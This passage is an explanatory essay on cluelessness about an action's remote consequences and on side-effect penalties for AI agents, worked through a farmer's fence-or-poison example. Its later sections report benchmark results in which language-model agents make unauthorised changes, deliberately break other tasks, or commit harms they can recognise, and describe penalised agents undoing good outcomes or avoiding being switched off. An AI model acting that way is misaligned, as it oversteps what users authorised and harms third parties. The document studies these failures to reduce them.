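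Moore suggested how someone might defend disregarding an action's remote consequences. An action has marked effects on a small area at first, but later events depend increasingly on circumstances that would have been the same anyway. The action's remaining effects are then slight changes spread over a wide area. Moore offered this only as a possible line of proof, and said that without a proof we have no rational ground for calling one action even probably right. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart was more confident. He wrote in 1973 that remote consequences rapidly approach zero, like the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

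Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that effects do not fade like this. When the farmer drives to buy wire, he delays other drivers by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and that delay is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and what that child does throughout life alters the timing of other conceptions. The number of people whose identity depends on the trip therefore grows with each generation.

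James Lenman had used the same kind of effect in 2000 to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out the argument in steps. Many important actions, and a great many trivial ones, affect who will exist, so their foreseeable consequences are a tiny fraction of their actual ones. If actual consequences determine what is right, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in initiating the Holocaust. But we can tell, so consequentialism is false.

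MIT considers one reply close to von Wright's. In ordinary speech, a coincidence or another person's voluntary action often breaks a causal chain, so we could refuse to count what follows as a consequence of the original action. But people seem to have the same reason to relieve a famine whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it. Someone who cares about results is unlikely to stop caring because another person's choice came between the action and the result.

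The unknown effects, though large, are unlikely to cancel out completely. Suppose that 10,000 later differences between the fence and the poison are each worth one point and are equally likely to favour either. Their total will differ from zero by about 80 on average, and it will reverse the fence's lead of 18 about 42% of the time. Adding more such differences makes the typical total larger and brings the chance of a reversal closer to 50%. The farmer therefore has almost no idea whether the fence will turn out better.

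### Unknown effects that cancel in expectation

He can still have good reason to build it. An agent who chooses by expected utility needs to know only whether the unknown effects are more likely to favour one option, not how they will turn out. For any story in which driving out for wire leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which staying at home does. If the farmer gives both stories the same probability, they add nothing to the expected difference between the options, and building the fence is still better by 18. The 10,000 small differences in the example also have an expected total of zero, although their actual total probably won't be zero. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is no problem for anyone.

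Lenman objected that this reasoning depends on the *principle of indifference*, which requires equal probabilities for possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Applied without restriction, the principle gives contradictory probabilities. Suppose all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour. The probability that the cover is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are ten different colours, including red.

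Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. If people know nothing about a coin except that someone is about to toss it, nobody thinks it arbitrary for them to give heads a probability of a half. Doctors also rely on some form of indifference when they draw conclusions from medical trials, because the calculation requires a starting probability. In the dictator case, it is clear how to divide up the possibilities, since each story has an exact counterpart.

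Real cases may not divide neatly into simple cluelessness and the harder kind Greaves describes. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes. A simple case can easily become a harder one, because a farmer who thinks about the trip for long enough will find some reason to expect its effects to tend in one direction.

### Reasons on both sides

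Greaves calls the harder kind *complex cluelessness*. The agent has reasons to think one option's remote effects will tend to be much better, other reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents the deaths of young children. But preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population, both because the survivors may have children and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. The combined effects on other people could be larger than the benefit to the children saved, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not justify giving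 them equal weight.

The farmer could face something similar if his neighbours copy whatever he does. If the whole valley used fences instead of poison, more owls would survive, but the wire might stop hedgehogs from moving between fields. Suppose he cares what the valley will be like in a hundred years, and that fencing will make it either 1,000 points better or 1,000 points worse than poison would. He thinks the probability that it will be better could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and he could not narrow that range by investigating further.

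If the probability is *p*, the expected remote difference is 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*):

| Probability that fencing is better for the valley | Expected remote difference | Fence's total lead over poison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −200 | −182 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.6 | +200 | 218 |

The fence is ahead only if the probability is above 0.491. Counting the dog, the brambles and the cost of wire, the farmer found that the fence led by 18, but the range of remote differences is 400 points wide. This is not a tie by Raz's test either, since a discount on the wire worth 5 only moves the fence's possible lead from between −182 and 218 to between −177 and 223, so the fence still might not be ahead.

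### Settling on a probability

On the orthodox view of rational belief, the farmer should settle on a single probability as best he can, rather than a range, and act on it. If he settles on 0.5, he builds the fence, but at 0.48 poison is ahead by 22. Greaves allows that this view may be right. It at least guarantees that the farmer can compare the options.

It also makes the decision depend on a difference of two hundredths that he cannot justify. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, object that such precise figures are arbitrary and do not reflect the evidence, especially when people know there are possibilities they haven't thought of. Like Greaves, they represent the agent's belief by a set of probabilities. The farmer has to do something. If he builds the fence, he acts as he would if the probability were above 0.491, but this does not show that he had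 reason to think it was.

An agent with a set of probabilities needs a new rule for choosing, because an option can have a different expected utility on each of them. Greaves compares three rules. On the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so the farmer may use either the fence or the poison. On the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no alternative is better on *any* of those probabilities, so he may use neither. On the third, called supervaluational, it is indeterminate which option is permissible, which does not help the farmer choose. Greaves thinks this rule best explains why people find such decisions so uncomfortable, because they want to do what is permissible and there is no definite fact about what that is.

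Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that the liberal rule conflicts with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money or time. If the indirect effects are important enough and hard enough to predict, donating to prevent malaria may be no more required than donating to grant wishes to sick children.

How often this happens depends on how wide the range of probabilities should be. Greaves and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that no plausible amount of imprecision undermines the case for giving priority to the far future. Kollin and colleagues think this is overconfident, because attempts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone make a biological weapon. These examples show that there are reasons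 on both sides, but not how strong those reasons are. Someone could accept both examples and still put the probability of doing good between 0.6 and 0.8, which is imprecise but enough to act on if the possible good and harm are equally large.

### Rules of thumb

The farmer could follow a rule such as "use the least harmful method that will do the job" instead of estimating remote effects. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) defend this kind of answer in *Heuristics for clueless agents*. They worry that cluelessness could leave people unable to decide, or make ordinary decisions far too demanding. They use Simon's notion of procedural rationality to argue that a clueless agent can often deliberate rationally by following a simple rule, even without knowing which action is best.

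*Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?* questions how far past success supports such rules. Success where people could see the results does not show that a rule works well over centuries. The farmer's rule has kept dogs alive, but nobody has checked how it affects valleys a hundred years later. This objection seems right if the farmer follows the rule to improve the distant future. It is weaker if he follows the rule because he needs some way to decide, and this one takes little effort and works well for the things he can check.

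### Leaving the unclear effects out

Many people would ignore the hundred-year question and build the fence. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a theory, which they call *bracketing*. Under bracketing, an agent sets aside the effects it is clueless about and decides based on the rest.

In their version of the choice between charities, the malaria donation gives one child 10 units of value, and the wish donation gives a sick child a wish worth 1. Future people lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they do not. The probability of running out is 0.3 after the wish donation and somewhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after the malaria donation. The wish donation therefore has an expected value of 6 and the malaria donation anywhere from −60 to 15, so neither is clearly better. If the agent brackets future people, the malaria donation is better, by 10 to 1.

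There are two ways to decide what to set aside. *Bottom-up* bracketing considers each person separately, leaves out everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. *Top-down* bracketing looks for the largest groups for which the comparison of totals is clear. It ranks one option above another if it is better for at least one such group and worse for none. Both favour the malaria donation, but they can disagree. Suppose an agent has no idea how likely rain is:

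| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 1, Ben 10, Cara 0 | Ann 1, Ben 0, Cara 10 |
| Option B | Ann 0, Ben 0, Cara 20 | Ann 0, Ben 20, Cara 0 |

A is clearly better for Ann, but which option is better for Ben and for Cara depends on the weather. Bottom-up bracketing therefore counts only Ann and favors A. But the total is 20 under B and 11 under A, whatever the weather. Top-down bracketing counts all three people together and favors B, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing.

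*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends choosing A because Ann could complain if the agent chose B, whereas neither Ben nor Cara can say that A is clearly worse for them. This argument may appeal to someone who thinks an agent must justify its choice to each person separately. It would not persuade an agent like the farmer, who adds up everything he cares about, because choosing A would be certain to lose him 9 points.

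Both kinds of bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Again, the agent has no idea how likely rain is:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Option X | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Ben 10 |
| Option Y | Ann 1, Ben 20 | Ann 1, Ben 2 |
| Option Z | Ann 0, Ben 10 | Ann 0, Ben 20 |

Option X beats option Y because X is better for Ann and the effect on Ben is unclear, and Y beats option Z for the same reason. But Z is clearly better than X for Ben, by enough to put Z ahead. An agent that followed these rankings one at a time could pay a little for each exchange and end up with the option it started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the agent compare whole plans, after discarding any plan that involves choosing something clearly worse in total. They concede that their method may not always recommend gathering information when it should.

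It is also unclear how to divide up the effects. If the farmer treats the future valley as a single item, he brackets it and builds the fence. But suppose he counts owls and hedgehogs separately, and is sure that fencing is much better for owls and much worse for hedgehogs. The effects on his farm and the owls together clearly favour the fence, while those on his farm and the hedgehogs together clearly favour the poison, so top-down bracketing gives no answer. Impartial Partially would divide effects by individual, since individuals are what an altruist cares about. This is a natural choice, but who will exist often depends on the action. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time might work better, though it is hard to see why a region should matter in its own right.

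Even if the division is agreed, the bracketed effects may matter more than the rest. For this reason, Anthony DiGiovanni, who helped develop the theory, had earlier doubted that its verdicts were morally urgent. *Impartial Partially* replies that people do not worry in this way about large effects that cancel in expectation. But with such effects people have a reason to expect a difference of zero, and the farmer has no such reason in the case of the valley.

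### How far the agent's concern reaches

These difficulties all arise because the farmer cares a great deal about the valley in a hundred years. If he cared only about his field, his dog and the next ten years, the remote effects would not matter to him and the fence would lead by 18 points. If he gave the future valley a twentieth of its original weight, the 1,000 points would become 50, the expected remote difference would lie between −10 and 10, and the fence would still lead by at least 8. With this range of probabilities, the fence stays ahead as long as he gives the valley less than 9% of its original weight.

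Greaves points out that the problem can also arise for someone who cares only about their own family, and that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children can have the same structure. Most people accept some arbitrariness in such decisions, and she thinks being paralysed by all of them would be closer to an illness than to good reasoning. She leaves open whether altruists who feel clueless are making the same mistake or their discomfort has some other source.

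Von Wright thought that feeling overwhelmed by how little people can know about what is good for them was one of the things that could draw someone to a religious view of life, on which only God knows. But on his account of a person's good, a farmer who doesn't care about the distant future has no reason of his own to consider it. Someone could reply that the farmer *ought* to care about the people who will live then, but that is a moral criticism, and if he accepted it, he would also have to accept the uncertainty about remote consequences.

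## Artificial agents whose stated goal leaves things out

A farmer who ignores the distant future because he doesn't care about it makes no mistake by his own standards, but a machine working for him may ignore things he does care about. Suppose he wants the machine to clear his field and writes its goal himself, as 100 points for a field without rabbits minus the cost of the work. He forgets to mention the dog. The machine scores the poison at 85 and the fence at 60, so it lays the poison.

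Looking further ahead would not help, because even if the machine predicts the dog's illness, the vet's bill and the farmer's misery, it gives each of them a value of zero. If the poison scored a single point more than the fence, the machine would choose it whatever happened to the dog. The governor who paid for dead cobras didn't know what his bounty would cause, but the machine can predict exactly what the poison will cause and still lay it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that such an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task.

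Since the farmer cannot list everything he wants left alone, computer scientists have proposed a general penalty on change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it in this form:

total reward = reward for the task − β × change

β sets how heavily the agent is penalized for changing its surroundings. A robot crossing a room might save a moment by walking through a vase, while a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the moment saved, but the penalty for breaking the eggs doesn't outweigh the value of the omelette. A strict rule against irreversible changes would protect the vase but would also prevent the robot from making the omelette.

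### Changed facts, blocked goals and spoiled plans

To use such a penalty, we need a way to measure change. In 2022, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, defined three kinds of side effect for planners like STRIPS:

- A *fluent side effect* is a change in some fact that the goal did not ask for. ("Fluent" is the planners' word for a fact that can change.)
- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but cannot afterwards.
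- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's way of reaching a goal stops working, even if a different way remains.

These definitions are broader than the sense of "side-effect" used so far, because they also count consequences of the aim. The first is especially crude because it counts an empty shelf and a sick dog equally. In the earlier plan for laying poison, "bait in shed" and "dog well" both become false. The other definitions come closer to what matters. If the farmer needs the dog to bring in the sheep, the poison has a goal side effect on the farmer. If the fence makes a neighbour walk round by the road to reach her own land, it has a policy side effect on her.

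Klassen and colleagues compared plans that change few facts with plans that block few of the goals of others. In their test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot cross the oil, but the truck can clean up to three squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts and blocked all three of these goals. A plan that minimised changed facts changed 13 and still blocked all three. A plan that minimised blocked goals blocked only one.

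This is one small example, and in some of the other test problems changing fewer facts did help a little. But the example shows why a smaller change to the world can be no better for those who live in it. To do better, the planner needed a list of goals the animals might have. Klassen and colleagues suggest weighting each goal by the probability that the next agent to act will pursue it, so the method depends on some knowledge of what others want.

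The method also considers only what others can do immediately after the plan ends, and assumes nobody else acts before then. It cannot protect a vase if the planner's description of the world doesn't include whether the vase is broken.

### Keeping options open

Krakovna and colleagues instead measure change by what the agent itself could still bring about. Their measure, *relative reachability*, compares the actual state of the world with a baseline state:

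change = average over all states *s* of max(R(baseline, *s*) − R(actual, *s*), 0)

R(*x*, *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, falls as the number of steps needed increases, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it brings a larger penalty. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the maximum penalty in both cases.

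In one experiment, a program had to push a box aside to reach a goal in a small grid. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. Neither route let the program restore the exact starting position. The program pushed the box into the corner when it had no penalty or used the older measure, but took the longer route when it used relative reachability.

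Turner and colleagues then replaced states with tasks. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could do at other tasks:

adjusted reward = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, nothing)

R(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best total score the agent could expect on another task *i* after taking that action, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The vertical bars mean that both gains and losses in ability count as change. Turner and colleagues counted gains because an agent that prevented people from switching it off would otherwise receive no penalty for the abilities it kept.

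Suppose the farmer's machine could later bring in the sheep with the dog's help, mow the field, or haul hay across it. If it does nothing now, it could score 10 at each task. The poison would reduce the score for the sheep to 2, and the fence would reduce the score for the hay to 8. Leaving the brambles aside, with λ at 300:

- Poison: 85 − 300 × 8/30 = 5
- Fence: 60 − 300 × 2/30 = 40

The machine builds the fence, although its stated goal doesn't mention the dog. If λ were below 125, the machine would still lay the poison, and if λ were above 900, it would do nothing.

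Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds, with 30 other tasks generated at random. An ordinary learning program caused the unwanted side effect in three of the worlds, while a planning program with the full method got the best outcome in all five. As few as five random tasks could be enough, which the researchers took as evidence that an agent's abilities at different tasks tend to rise and fall together.

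That may be less true on a farm. Each random task in the experiment gave a value to every arrangement of a few objects, so serious damage was likely to affect some of the scores. A farm machine might be able to do all its other tasks just as well without a dog.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside a small grid. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a more recent successor to attainable utility preservation, which allows other scoring functions in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ while the agent works. It offers a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so nobody has to guess in advance that λ should lie between 125 and 900. Someone still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable, and may leave one out, as the farmer did.

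### Change compared with what?

All these penalties need a *baseline*, the state with which the agent compares the result of its actions. The obvious choice is the world as it was when the agent started, but this gives the agent a reason to stop changes that would happen anyway.

Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The program can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led the program to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer can't undo eating it. A farm machine with this baseline might try to stop the farmer from selling his lambs.

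The agent could instead compare the result with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes what it has achieved. In another test, the program earned 50 points for taking a vase off a moving belt before it reached the end and broke. The vase would have broken if the program had done nothing, so the intact vase counted as a change at every later step. With five of the eight penalties tested, the program took the vase off, collected the points, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

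A third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, removes this incentive. At each step, the agent compares acting with doing nothing at that step. It receives a single penalty for moving the vase. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. All the penalties passed the vase test with this baseline.

The stepwise comparison must include delayed effects, since poison may not reach the dog until a week after the machine lays it. The agent therefore predicts what would happen if it did nothing further. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. If a program driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The crash would spill the coffee anyway, so the program is not penalized for spilling it.

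### Why end-effects need different treatment

Offsetting is especially worrying for end-effects, because they are often why someone wanted the goal achieved. Suppose the machine clears the field of rabbits and compares the result with a world in which it did nothing. Thicker grass lets the farmer keep ten more sheep. The farmer is pleased, but each extra sheep counts as a change and lowers the machine's score every year. If its goal was only to clear the field once, it can avoid losing points by letting the rabbits back in. If its goal was to keep the field clear, it still has a reason to spoil the extra grass in some other way. The machine that built a house for a homeless family in the earlier example would likewise have a reason to keep the family's prospects from improving.

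A penalty works much better on side-effects than on end-effects, because the machine can often reduce side-effects by changing the means, as when it chose the fence over the poison. It can usually reduce end-effects only by giving up the aim or by interfering afterwards. Since the farmer chose the aim, the machine should tell him about the brambles and let him decide whether a clear field is still worth having.

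Changing the baseline again could build in this distinction. The machine could compare the result with a world in which the field had become clear by itself. That world also has thicker grass and brambles, so the machine receives no penalty for either. The dog is unharmed there, so the machine is still penalized for harming it. The test for intention described earlier similarly held an outcome fixed.

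To use this baseline, the machine must identify the farmer's real aim and which consequences follow from it. The baseline also gives no weight to bad end-effects, so if the machine doesn't mention the brambles, nobody will consider them.

The stepwise baseline does not make this distinction. It stops the machine from undoing good end-effects but still penalizes the machine for causing them, which may deter it from pursuing a worthwhile aim. It can also discourage repairs. Suppose the machine opens a gate to bring in wire. It immediately incurs a penalty for all the sheep that would escape if it did nothing more. Shutting the gate later doesn't remove that penalty, and under attainable utility preservation it would add a second one. The robot truck, by contrast, got credit for cleaning up its oil because its planner considered only the final state. People usually want a machine to undo the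 harm it has done but not the good, and distance from a baseline does not distinguish the two.

### Learning what people want, and asking them

A machine could try to work out what the goal leaves out, instead of penalising every change. It can learn from demonstrations or from people's reactions to its behaviour. It can also treat the stated goal as evidence of what its designers wanted, and consider other goals that would have fitted the situations they had in mind. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed inferring people's preferences from the state of the world when the machine starts, since people have probably arranged it partly to suit themselves. For example, if a vase in a busy room is unbroken, people have probably been walking round it, which suggests that they want it intact.

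Krakovna and colleagues were unsure how well an agent could learn from human oversight to avoid side effects in general, because this would depend on how varied its lessons were. They expected a built-in penalty to be more reliable, but they did not test the two against each other. They also thought that combining them could reduce how much teaching an agent needs, and that people's feedback could show which states are most important to keep within reach.

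Language models have changed this comparison because they learn from so much human writing that they hardly need a demonstration to know that farmers don't want their dogs poisoned. The harder problem for them is making this knowledge affect what they do.

The machine could also ask the farmer how much he minds harm to the dog. Suppose it assigns equal probability to that harm being worth 0 or −80 to him. As before, the poison has an even chance of harming the dog, so it scores 85 if he doesn't mind and 45 if he does. The average is 65, which beats the fence's 60, so a machine that doesn't ask will lay the poison. If it asks, it can use the poison if he doesn't mind and the fence if he does, for an average of 72.5. It should therefore ask unless asking lowers the score by more than 7.5.

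Asking works only for consequences that the machine predicts and treats as possibly important. A general penalty can also protect things that the machine doesn't treat as possibly important, as long as it represents them. Shun Zhang and colleagues combined the two ideas in a planner that may change some features of the world freely but must ask its supervisor about others.

### How often current agents cause side effects

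*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often 11 language models made unauthorised changes while working with simulated email, calendars and support tickets. For each of 201 tasks, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared this list with the changes the model made. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs. They made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the successful ones. For example, a user asks a model to move a meeting to 11 a.m., and the model also sends new invitations to partners outside the company.

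The 12.8% partly reflects how the researchers scored ambiguous requests. In 45 tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails matched, the model was supposed to ask which one the user meant. These tasks automatically counted as successful, and any change the model made before asking counted as unauthorised. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

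DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. An agent can therefore cause fewer side effects without achieving less. However, the study measured whether changes were authorised, not whether they were harmful, and some users might welcome an unauthorised change such as an extra comment on a support ticket.

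In *ClashBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that needed something another task was already using, such as computer memory, a locked file or a meeting room. Across 17 models, agents completed their own task and left the other one broken in 44.5% of runs. One agent booked a room for a client by cancelling a team's regular meeting. Strictly, the cancellation was a means rather than a side-effect, but Klassen and colleagues would call the team's loss of the room a goal side effect.

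The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered with the other task. Every case was designed to contain a conflict, so the 44.5% figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

*SEAM* (2026) tests agents on everyday dangers that they can recognise only by combining two harmless facts, such as an allergy in one message and a recipe in another. The dangers include allergies, drug interactions and risks to children. The paper concludes, in the words of its title, that agents "know the harm between screens, and commit it anyway".

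Simple reminders have helped only a little. When Xie and colleagues added a sentence asking agents to avoid affecting existing work, the rate of successful disruption fell by about six percentage points, to 38.2%. They recommend limiting what agents can do, for example by isolating tasks from one another and restricting permissions. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a policy of asking for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% in the three models tested, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

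### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers know that users' instructions will be incomplete. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI, whose Model Spec describes how its models should behave, expects a model acting as an agent to fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the world. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a principle about side effects in September 2025. The notes' summary of the August 2026 update mentions no change to that principle.

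OpenAI (2025) instructs models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to keep their actions in proportion to the objective. Its examples of side effects include spending money, sending emails and deleting files. A model should consider the effects on people other than the user and prefer actions it can easily reverse. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for example, it might offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, it should reduce the risk if possible, such as by making a backup or doing a trial run. Yudkowsky's scheme similarly kept its most careful checks for actions with large or permanent effects.

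The model and the user should also agree on a scope, which covers what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The model must stay within this scope even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI also warns against asking too often, because users may start approving everything out of habit.

Under these instructions, the model should prefer small changes and ask questions. It should also guess to some extent what people want, by assuming that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person. The instructions contain no formula and no λ, so the model has to judge what is proportionate.

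OpenAI's examples of side effects mostly concern the means a model uses. Under a separate passage, the model may politely object to requests that would work against the user's own interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. A model that followed both passages would warn the farmer about the brambles before starting work, and if he still wanted the field cleared, it would build the fence.
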